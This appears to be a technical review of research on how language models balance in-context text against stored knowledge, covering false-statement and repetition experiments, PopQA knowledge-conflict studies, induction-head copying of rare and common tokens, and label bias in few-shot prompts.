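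The wording of the question mattered more. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and tried five ways of asking for the capital. Qwen3-14B gave the true capital 0% of the time with the original question and 95% of the time when the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract lists the largest such difference as 80 percentage points, but the body lists 95. The lower figure probably comes from a separate comparison that covered only Pythia.

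So Qwen3-14B had stored the capitals, but the original question didn't elicit them. The unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is" could be used to recheck the missing frequency effect. With it, 71% of the model's answers were memorised, so a difference between common and rare countries could show up.

Even irrelevant text could change the answer. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of in-context answers from Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. When the plant text came first and the false statement stood directly before the question, the share was only 41%. This difference is hard to explain by a simple preference for the most recent text.

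Outside Pythia, the same text had mixed effects. It raised the share of in-context answers by 23 percentage points in one Ministral 3 model and lowered it by 39 in another. Only a coherent passage supporting the false answer had a consistent effect. It raised the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

### Susceptibility and persuasion scores

The capital test records only which of two cities a model prefers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how far a text moves the probabilities of all possible answers. For a question q and an added text c, the persuasion score is

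persuasion(c, q) = Σ P(a | c, q) · log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

The sum runs over all answers a, and P(a | q) is the probability of an answer averaged over the different added texts. Suppose Warsaw has an average probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, but adding the text "The capital of Poland is London" changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. The persuasion score is then 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A text that has no effect scores 0. Any change in the probabilities gives a positive score, so a true statement that raises the probability of Warsaw also counts as persuasive.

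The susceptibility score belongs to the question and is the average persuasion score over all the added texts:

susceptibility(q) = average of persuasion(c, q) over all c

If Poland has a low score, the model's answer to questions about Poland hardly depends on the text before them. Unlike the capital test, the score doesn't require that text to contradict what the model learned in training, so it also works for invented names.

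Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact from YAGO, a database. For each kind they used 50 real names and 50 invented ones. In Pythia-6.9B, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any kind of fact.

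They then searched about a third of the Pile and counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its correct answer. These counts had a rank correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility in Pythia-6.9B, so the model's answers tended to be slightly harder to influence for common name–answer pairs. Susceptibility ranged from low to high among rare pairs but was seldom high among very common ones.

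In Fouilhé and colleagues' capital test, the correlation between a country's frequency and memorised answers was 0.60 for a Pythia model of the same size. The difference from Du and colleagues' result may come partly from how they calculated the average susceptibility score. They used 600 added texts for each kind of fact, and each name appeared in only six of them. Poland's score would therefore depend mostly on statements about other countries. Texts that mentioned the name in question were significantly more persuasive than texts that didn't, for at least 95% of the kinds of fact with open questions. A susceptibility score based only on texts about Poland would be closer to the capital test.

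### Repeating the false statement

In an appendix, Fouilhé and colleagues varied prompt frequency by stating the false capital one, two, four or eight times before the question, using 2,000 prompts and the seven Pythia models. With one statement, the models preferred the false city in 29% to 96% of cases, depending on their size. With two, the range narrowed to the 85% to 97% mentioned earlier. Four or eight statements added little, because few cases remained in which the models preferred the true capital.

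In Pythia-2.8B, repeating the false statement once raised the false city's share from 29% to at least 85%, multiplying its odds by about 14 or more. The share of memorised answers in the same model differed by 62 percentage points between the rarest and the most common countries. A second copy of one sentence can therefore affect the answer about as much as the whole range of country frequencies.

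The researchers report the effect of repetition for each model size, but not separately for countries that are common and rare in the training data. The results therefore can't show whether it takes more repetitions of a false statement to displace a well-known capital. The 2,000 prompts should already include both kinds of country, so the researchers could probably check this with the existing data. They would need to compare log-odds, because nearly all the answers are the same after two false statements.

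Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, ran a similar test with trivia questions. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly at first, which avoids the problem of unknown facts. They then put a false statement before the question up to ten times. The table shows the share of answers that were still correct.

| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
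|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

The second copy again had a large effect, and later copies added less. For GPT-4o, the second copy lowered accuracy more than the first. Asking for the "true" answer raised accuracy, and GPT-4o then got 81% right even after ten copies. Fastowski and Kasneci measured only whether the answer was correct, so some wrong answers may not have come from the false statement. They also didn't separate well-known facts from obscure ones.

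An exact copy adds no new evidence, so its effect could come from the model's tendency to continue a repeated pattern. That explanation is less likely when the passages are worded differently. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Llama 2 70B chose between its memorised answer and a false one after reading passages supporting each. With one passage on each side, it gave the memorised answer 58% of the time. A second passage for the false answer lowered this to 22%, and a second passage for the memorised answer raised it to 73%. The number of passages can therefore matter even without exact repetition. Several models in the paper also kept to their memorised answers more often on popular topics, but no experiment varied popularity and the number of passages together.

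Repetition doesn't make every model rate a statement as more true. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models play a social media user who saw the same post in five successive news feeds. The models then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated post higher for truth in particular, while Qwen2.5 7B rated it as more true, important, interesting and positive. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. Because the other three posts were new to the models, the higher ratings could come from seeing the post once rather than from the four repetitions.

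## Answering questions when documents contradict well-known facts

The capital-city experiments covered one kind of fact and mostly small open models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, about films, books and people. When the prompt contained only a false statement and a question, four of the five almost always gave the false answer, however popular the subject was. The models resisted false statements about popular subjects better when the prompt also contained their own earlier answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from training and how much from the extra text.

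### PopQA and page views

The 450 questions came from PopQA, which *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* also used. PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. Each starts from a subject, a relation and an object, such as *The Dark Knight*, director and Christopher Nolan. A template turns the first two into "Who directed The Dark Knight?" PopQA measures popularity by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a proxy for how common the film's name is, not for how often it appears with the director's.

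Jeripity Venkata took 150 questions from each of three ranges of monthly views: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same kind, such as another director, and stated it as fact in a sentence like "The director of The Dark Knight is David Nutter."

Without the false statement, the models answered between 40% (DeepSeek V3) and 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. As in the capital-city test, some of the popularity effect could therefore come from facts the models never learned. The paper acknowledges that its main analysis doesn't control for this.

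### One false statement

The study presented the false statement in several settings. In the simplest, only the question followed it. In another, the user's message also quoted the model's earlier answer ("You said ..."). In a third, the conversation began with the question and the model's answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. A fourth included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer, first for the least popular third of the questions and then for the most popular third.

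| Model | False statement alone | User quotes the earlier answer | Earlier answer in the model's own turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 98.0 / 91.3 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.7 / 98.0 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
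| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 82.0 / 52.7 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

With the false statement alone, popularity made a clear difference only for Llama. Llama resisted the false statement on 60 questions, most of which it had answered correctly without it. In a few cases the false answer was absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

The other four models gave the false answer so close to 100% of the time that any effect of popularity would be hard to see. DeepSeek failed to give the false answer 4 times out of 150 for the least popular subjects and 9 times for the most popular. The odds of the false answer were therefore less than half as high for the most popular subjects, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

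Other recent tests also found that one contradicting text is usually enough to change a model's answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, translated PopQA questions into ten languages and tested six models. When a model had answered correctly without a passage, it kept that answer only about 13% of the time when given a passage that contradicted it. However, the prompts told the models to answer from the passage, so some of this was just the models following instructions.

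Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave models facts from a knowledge graph, some of them altered, and let the models use their own knowledge too. When the facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 8.2% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 8B got 12.0%, although they could answer all of these questions without being given any facts. Llama gave a wrong answer in about 20% of cases, so most of the time it gave no answer.

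A document can suppress a memorised answer without replacing it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that even irrelevant passages can have this effect. When given one, ChatGPT gave its memorised answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. A low share of memorised answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted the document's claims.

### After the model has answered

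In the conversation setting, popular facts resisted more. Jeripity Venkata measured this with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the false answer against the memorised one:

log-odds of the false answer = a + β · ln(page views + 1)

The coefficient β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50 and was −0.39 for Claude. Since e^(−0.39) is about 0.68, the odds of the false answer fall by about 32% each time page views grow by a factor of 2.7. A tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 0.41. If Claude gives the false answer seven times for each time it keeps its own answer, or 87.5% of the time, then for a subject with ten times as many page views the odds would be about 2.8 to 1, or 74%.

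Gemini had the largest coefficient but the smallest change in percentage points (1.5), because near 100% a small change in the percentage is a large change in the odds. Gemini's estimate also depends on very few exceptions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to −0.10. The effect is no longer significant if answers that match neither option count as a separate outcome.

DeepSeek gave such answers 25.5% of the time, and the table appears to count them as failures to give the false answer. Therefore, in more than half of the cases where DeepSeek appeared to resist the false answer, it was not keeping its earlier answer. The paper's discussion also reports that GPT-5.5 gave the false answer on 94.6% of popular facts, but this figure is for the least popular third.

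*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found a similar difference between commercial models. GPT and Claude kept their memorised answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. On all but one of the paper's datasets, models adopted the document's answer in most cases.

Popularity may not be the best predictor for every kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that tend to change or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted persuasion better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a related idea by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found that edits had no effect once the analysis included page views. The test may have missed an effect, because facts such as a film's director don't change and the count covered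 edits to the whole entry rather than just the fact in question.

Page views also can't show which obscure facts a model has stored. In a follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among obscure questions, confidence was unrelated to page views but correlated weakly (0.13) with whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the false statement.

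### The earlier answer is also text in the prompt

The conversation setting doesn't isolate stored knowledge. In the simplest setting, the prompt contains the false answer once and the memorised answer not at all. In the conversation setting, it contains each once, because the program first ran the question alone, saved the model's response and inserted it as an earlier turn. The model's resistance to the false answer could therefore come from that earlier turn, from its weights or from both.

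The wording of the inserted responses may also vary with popularity. A model might answer firmly about a famous film and hedge about an obscure one. That answer would then be in the prompt when the model either follows or rejects the new source, so some of the popularity effect could come from the difference in wording.

The setting in which the user quotes the earlier answer partially controls for the extra mention of that answer. GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer almost every time in this setting, so the extra mention alone can't explain its additional resistance when the answer appears in its own turn. The extra mention could explain the additional resistance in Llama, because the quoted answer had about the same effect as the answer in its own turn (52.7% and 53.8% false answers for popular subjects). Even for GPT-5.5, the two settings differ in more than who states the answer, because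 the conversation also asks the question twice and includes the words "New source disagrees".

A better control would replace the answer in the model's turn with a different name and keep the wording the same. For *The Dark Knight*, the name could be Greta Gerwig, whom neither the model nor the document gave. If the model kept Gerwig as often as Nolan, its resistance to the document would come from the text of its earlier turn. If it kept Nolan more often, and the gap grew with page views, the gap would reflect what the model had stored. A first turn that names nobody would show how much the extra turn and the announcement of a new source matter by themselves.

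Pham Van and Tran's method relies on a similar step. Before answering, the model writes notes on what it recalls about the facts in the prompt, then reads them along with the document. When the document contained wrong facts, this raised accuracy on questions the models could answer without it from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. The information in the notes came largely from the weights, but it influenced the answers much more once it was also in the prompt.

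### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with one of two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer in every case that counted. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6.1% of the cases that counted, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%.

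These percentages leave out answers that matched neither option. Comparing them with the results for each third of the questions shows that about 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's matched neither. Claude gave the false answer only five times, but it gave the expected memorised answer about 61 times, not 92.4% of the time as the paper states. The instruction was therefore better at removing the document's answer than at bringing back the memorised one.

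Under this instruction, the models still resisted contradictions of popular facts more than contradictions of obscure ones, as the last column of the table shows. This setting includes no earlier answer from the model, so the result is better evidence of a training effect than the conversation. However, each percentage in that column is based on only 33 or 34 questions, and the models may simply have known fewer of the obscure answers.

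Such an instruction may also work less well against a convincing passage than against a single flat statement. In *Task Matters* (2025), contradicting documents lowered accuracy even on tasks that required only the model's own knowledge, and more plausible documents lowered it more. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the paper, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the documents were highly plausible.

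### When documents disagree with each other

A prompt can also contain several documents, some supporting the memorised answer and some contradicting it. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that other models, like Llama 2 70B, tend to favour the answer that more documents support. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, each model first answered a PopQA question without documents and wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT wrote a passage for a rival answer. The researchers dropped questions on which the model changed its answer even after reading only its own passage. The model then chose between the memorised answer, the rival answer and "uncertain", and the researchers calculated

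memorisation ratio = memorised answers / (memorised answers + rival answers)

The table gives this ratio in per cent.

| Documents for the memorised answer | Documents for the rival answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4 | 43.0 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

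When one document supported GPT-4's memorised answer and another contradicted it, the odds that GPT-4 gave that answer were about 1.9 to 1. A second supporting document raised the odds to about 10 to 1, while a second contradicting document lowered them only to about 1 to 1. GPT-4 was therefore affected more by supporting documents. Llama 2 70B was affected more by contradicting ones, as a second supporting document roughly doubled its odds and a second contradicting document cut them to about a fifth.

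All three models also gave more memorised answers with two documents on each side than with one. This might mean that agreement with memory matters more as the amount of text grows. But some of the extra documents were Wikipedia passages, which may have been more convincing than the documents the models wrote.

The order of the documents strongly affected some models' answers. Llama 2 7B gave its memorised answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the rival passage did. GPT-4's answers hardly depended on the order. The researchers randomised the order when they varied the number of documents, so it shouldn't explain the results in the table.

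For popular subjects, GPT-4's memorisation ratio reached about 80% when the prompt contained one document supporting the memorised answer and one contradicting it. As in the conversation setting, this effect could come partly from the text if the model wrote better passages about famous subjects.

*Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem in its popularity test by giving models only contradicting passages. On PopQA, models relied mostly on the passages for obscure subjects and increasingly on memory as popularity rose from about 100 to 1,000,000 page views. A separate test gave Llama 2 7B ordinary search questions, without a popularity measure. The prompts ranged from two truthful passages and no misleading ones to two misleading passages and no truthful ones, with irrelevant passages added to bring the total to 5, 10 or 20. The model tended to follow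 whichever side, truthful or misleading, had more passages.

Jin and colleagues also found that the answers a model keeps after reading contradictory passages aren't always right. On one set of questions, ChatGPT kept 18% of its correct answers after reading false passages but 51% of its incorrect answers after reading true ones. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick kept its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones, but that newer study used false statements to contradict both kinds of answer.

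### More evidence or more repetition?

Following the majority can be sensible if the documents are independent. Pham Van and Tran describe the choice between a document and memory with Bayes' rule:

log(odds that the document is right) = log(prior odds) + log(P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | memory right))

The odds here compare the document with the model's memory. The prior odds depend on how reliable each source usually is, so they should favor the model's memory more on subjects where its recall is usually accurate. A second independent document should shift the odds further, but a reworded copy of the first should add almost nothing.

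In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then read up to ten paragraphs that opposed their initial answer. The paragraphs either came from different web pages or were rewordings of a single page. Depending on the model, the models changed their answer in 63 to 68% of cases after reading different pages and in 70 to 77% after reading rewordings.

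When paragraphs from different pages did change an answer, fewer were needed, an average of 1.3 to 1.5 compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for rewordings. Repetition therefore had an advantage only as paragraphs accumulated. Part of this advantage may come from style, because a language model wrote the rewordings, while the other paragraphs were raw web text, which an automated judge mostly rated as weak evidence. Rewording the different pages too would remove this difference in style. When the prompt started with one paragraph on each side, answers changed less often, and repetition lost its advantage in Llama 3.1 70B.

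Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition from the number of sources more cleanly. They used invented people, buildings and events, so models had no memorised answer. The prompt contained tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's profession, and named a source for each table. When a government agency and a social media user each had one table, most of the 13 open models favoured the agency.

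The researchers then added support for the social media side in three ways. Showing a separate, identical table for each of two users changed the models' preferences by 34 percentage points on average. Naming both users above a single table changed them by only 6 points. Showing one user's table twice changed them by 30 points, even though this added no new source. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text. Telling them that repetition shouldn't influence their choice reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it.

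These results separate prompt frequency from the amount of evidence, but they don't show how either interacts with training. Schuster and colleagues removed stored knowledge on purpose, and Naphade didn't measure popularity. The two older studies measured popularity and the number of documents in separate experiments.

PopQA would make it easy to vary training-data frequency and prompt frequency together. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly without documents, add one, two, four or eight documents that contradict the answer, and check whether each extra document shifts the log-odds less for popular subjects.

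In Claude, ten times as many page views lowered the log-odds of the false answer by about 0.9. A second document contradicting the fact raised them by about 0.6 in GPT-4 and 1.6 in Llama 2 70B. A tenfold difference in popularity may therefore offset about one extra document, but this is only a rough guess because the figures come from different models and very different prompts.

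## Copying random sequences made of common and rare tokens

A random sequence of tokens has no stored answer that could compete with the prompt, as there could be in the document tests. A model can repeat the sequence only by copying it from the prompt, so training frequency can matter only if it affects copying. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models copied random sequences almost perfectly, but less accurately when the tokens were rarer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later used only whole words and found a clear effect in only the smallest of five models. The lower accuracy may therefore be due more to certain unusual tokens than to rarity in general.

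### How an induction head copies

Suppose a prompt contains the words "lamp river coin", then some other words, then "lamp river" again. Most language models will continue with "coin". This copying relies on induction heads and takes two steps, neither of which requires information about what the words mean. First, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "coin" holds the information that "river" preceded it. When "river" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "coin".

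In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained a tiny model in which these steps are easy to see, because each head can take information from only one earlier position at a time. The prompts listed pairs of tokens and then repeated the first token of each pair, and the model had to supply the second. One head linked the two tokens of each pair, and a head in the next layer used that link to find the second token. After training on lists of eight pairs, the model made almost no mistakes on lists of 4,096.

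Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that models complete the pattern A B … A with B "regardless of what A and B are" (quoted by Niu and colleagues). Copying would then follow a symbolic rule that works as well for rare tokens as for common ones.

### Sequences that no model has memorised

Niu and colleagues built each prompt from a random prefix, a target token, random filler and the prefix again. In the example above, "lamp river" is the prefix and "coin" is the target. They drew the tokens from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, and tested each model on 1,000 sequences per setting. They counted an answer as correct if the target was the model's most probable next token. Training data is extremely unlikely to contain such a sequence, and a random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries. The table gives the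 accuracy in per cent with ten tokens of filler.

| Tokens in the prefix | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 21.8 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With a ten-token prefix, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights got more than 98% right, while those with 70 million or fewer got less than 5%. The larger models can't have memorised these random sequences, so they must have learned a way of copying that works on new sequences.

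The one-token prefix is the simplest form of the pattern A B … A, and even Pythia-12B completed it only 82% of the time. Longer matches clearly improved accuracy. In another test, Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens near the end of the prefix, using different ones each time the prefix appeared, and Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. The token directly before the target was the same both times, so a rule based only on that token would have worked as well as before.

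The models also had trouble working out which item to copy. Each prompt gave several examples of a four-token list followed by the token from one position in the list, which was the same in every example. The models then had to pick the token in that position from a new list. Pythia-12B got 78% right when the position was first and 90% when it was last, but only 22% when it was second and 30% when it was third. Picking one of the four tokens at random would give 25%. So even with ordinary tokens, the models' use of the prompt is less general than a symbolic rule would be.

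### Accuracy by vocabulary position

Niu and colleagues varied training frequency by using a token's position in the tokenizer's vocabulary as a proxy. They drew all the tokens in a sequence from the same range of 1,000 neighbouring positions and used ten tokens each for the prefix and the filler. Accuracy tended to fall towards later positions, which usually belong to rarer tokens. The correlation between position and accuracy was −0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, and −0.76 in Pythia-12B.

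Four Llama models showed the same trend, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.94 for the first 100,000 positions. Their accuracy dropped sharply at position 100,000, where 28,000 extra tokens for languages other than English begin. Those tokens differ from the others in language as well as frequency, so rarity may not be the only cause of the drop.

All these correlations are highly significant, but they measure how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. A straight-line fall from 99% to 98% would give a correlation of −1, and so would one from 99% to 20%. The size of the drop matters more for judging whether a model can use a prompt full of rare tokens, but Niu and colleagues give numbers only for the correlations and show the accuracy for each range in charts.

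Copying also appeared first for common tokens. In the first 512 steps of training, Pythia-12B copied at most 0.8% of sequences from the most common ranges and none from the others. By step 1,000 it could copy some sequences, mostly of common tokens, and by steps 2,000 to 4,000 the rarer ones had largely caught up. For Pythia models with at least 410 million weights, the correlation was strongest, at roughly −0.95, around step 1,000. It weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. The gap between common and rare tokens was similar at all model sizes, so Niu and colleagues conclude that larger models or longer training won't remove it.

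Part of the early gap probably arises because the model has seen few examples of rare tokens. Pythia trains on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2.1 million per step. A token that makes up one in a million of these would have occurred about 2,000 times by step 1,000 and 300,000 times by the end of training. The model may learn to copy before it learns to recognise and produce the rarer tokens.

The model took longer to learn tasks that combine the prompt with stored knowledge. One task was to translate a word after seeing other words translated. In another, the prompt said that Canada and Germany had swapped capitals and that Canada's was now Berlin, then asked for Germany's (Ottawa). Translation improved gradually until late in training, without the sudden jump seen in copying. Accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated much more.

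### A rule or a statistical habit?

Niu and colleagues conclude that copying is a general ability that still depends on token statistics, rather than pure memorisation or a symbolic algorithm. Their control group suggests that it depends on whether a token is a whole word as well as on how frequent the token is. In that group, which used common whole-word tokens from the Brown corpus, the models with at least 410 million weights got 98.6% to 99.9% right, better than for any range of vocabulary positions. That includes the earliest range, which should contain many of the most frequent tokens but also single characters and short fragments.

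Only 26,863 of the 50,277 entries in Pythia's vocabulary are whole words in unaccented Latin letters, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. The rest include word fragments, numbers, punctuation and other scripts. A fragment can make one next token very likely, as "Budap" does with "est". If "coin" followed "Budap" the first time in the prompt, the model has to predict "coin" over "est" to copy the sequence correctly. This would be a small knowledge conflict, and it could lower accuracy even if the induction heads worked equally well for all tokens.

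Some tokens are also so rare that the model can hardly have learned them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 50,063 vocabulary entries occur in Pythia's training text; the other 214 never do. A model may fail to copy such a token because it can't tell it apart from others or has never learned to produce it. Even a perfect symbolic rule for copying would then fail, so these errors don't show that the copying is statistical.

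Niu and colleagues drew each whole sequence from one frequency range, so a rare target always followed a rare prefix. Pairing a rare prefix with a common target, and the reverse, could show whether models have trouble finding the match or producing the answer.

Brösamle's tiny models offer better evidence that ordinary attention doesn't follow an exact rule. When the same token had several different partners in the list, the model with exact-match attention predicted the most recent one, while a standard model spread its probability over the different partners.

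### Whole words with counted frequencies

Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided most of the problems with vocabulary position by counting every token in Pythia's training text. They kept only lowercase whole words and sorted them into four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths. Together, the bands covered about a 140-fold range in frequency. Each sequence had a five-token prefix and ten tokens of filler, all from one band.

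Pythia-70M correctly copied 30.1% of the sequences made of the rarest tokens and 67.0% of those made of the most common. The four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, copied at least 92.9% correctly in every frequency band, and frequency had no significant effect on their accuracy.

This doesn't rule out a small effect. The significance test used only 15 accuracy figures per model, so it could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. The words in the rarest band of the main analysis also weren't very rare, since each had occurred roughly 400,000 times or more in training. The researchers left out a fifth, rarer band, which had only 97 suitable words.

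The choice of tokens, or some other detail of the set-up, seems to matter more than frequency did here. Niu and colleagues also used common words, but Pythia-160M got only 48.5% right in their experiment at the same prefix and filler lengths. One possible cause is that words drawn from ordinary text can repeat by accident and create competing matches, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues never used a word twice except in the repeated prefix.

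They mainly wanted to know whether models use different internal parts to copy common and rare words. They searched for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to do the task. A program removed connections one at a time and left out those that hardly affected the output. They ran it three times per model on each of the four bands and on a mixture of them, which gave 75 circuits.

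Copying rare tokens initially seemed to require extra parts of the model. In Pythia-410M, the circuits for the rarest band of tokens contained 4.9% of all connections, compared with 4.1% for the most common band. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the two more common bands, but circuits found with the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones.

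Further tests suggested that the bands share one mechanism. Connections that the program had selected for only one band helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as they helped that band, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to nearly match the full circuits' accuracy. These shared connections included those of nearly all the induction heads. The program also produced quite different circuits when the researchers ran it again on the same band, so different circuits for two bands don't prove that the model handles those bands differently.

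The researchers also replaced the internal state at the end of one prompt with the state from a prompt in another band. The larger models then gave the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. A late internal state may already contain the finished answer, which limits what this result shows. But when the researchers trained small models to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another, they could tell the two apart with the same procedure.

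These models therefore appear to copy ordinary words in the same way, whether the words are common or rare. GPT-4.1's high accuracy in recognising nonsense strings is also consistent with a fairly general ability to use unfamiliar material in a prompt.

### Repetition in ordinary text

Copying can also explain why models predict well in ordinary text that resembles little of their training data. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) noticed this in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, while studying why some tokens are harder to predict than others. They compared the predictions of OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B. They estimated how rare a context was by counting how many other contexts in a large sample of text gave the 13B model a similar internal state. Unexpectedly, the two models agreed closely in one group of rare contexts.

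In that group, 61% of the next tokens had followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, compared with 11.2% elsewhere. The figures were 33% and 3.4% when Zucchet and colleagues required the two preceding tokens to match.

Repeated tokens alone don't explain this difference. The preceding token had occurred before in 74% of cases in the group and 47% elsewhere. When it had, the next token matched one of its earlier continuations about 82% of the time in the group and 24% elsewhere. When the match covered the two preceding tokens, the shares were about 92% and 31%. Longer matches therefore predict the next token better, so training on ordinary text should favor copying more readily after them. This could explain why Pythia copied so much better after ten matching tokens than after one.

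The figures show only where copying was possible. Some of the examples come from the Bible and Shakespeare's *Troilus and Cressida*, which the models may have partly memorised. The estimate of rarity is also unreliable for rare contexts. On artificial text with known counts, its rank correlation with the true frequency was 0.92 when common contexts had more weight, but only 0.24 when all contexts had equal weight.

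Brösamle tested this more directly by removing the earlier occurrence of a repeated token pair and measuring how much worse the prediction became. He trained several kinds of language model and chose pairs that occurred twice in a document but at most 100 times per 10 billion training tokens. Most were parts of names or technical terms. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, predicted the second token of a repeated pair well even when the two occurrences were far apart.

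Gated DeltaNet, which compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, did worse as the distance to the earlier occurrence grew. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence made the right token only about twice as probable as when random tokens replaced it, compared with about eight times as probable for the model with exact-match attention.

A standard model can therefore copy a pair that was very rare in training, but the tokens in that pair may still be common. Brösamle also mainly compares types of model, not rare and common pairs. The same method could compare rare and common pairs if it measured how much the pair's earlier occurrence improves the prediction, since a model can often predict the second half of a common pair from its weights alone.

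## Predicting coin flips and labels from the counts in a prompt

Unlike a copying test, which has one right answer, some prompts contain several possible answers that occur different numbers of times, and the model has to choose between them. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt and answers whose words were common in pre-training. Later researchers describe the counts in the prompt as evidence and the frequencies in pre-training as a prior, which Bayes' rule combines. Coin-flip experiments partly support this description, but models often give the evidence the wrong weight.

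### Frequent labels and common label names

A typical prompt contained four film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by one without a label. Half of the reviews in the test were positive, but when most of the examples had one label, the smallest GPT-3 model gave that label far too often. Zhao and colleagues call this majority label bias. The same bias appeared with factual questions, where 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt's four worked examples, although one of those answers was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

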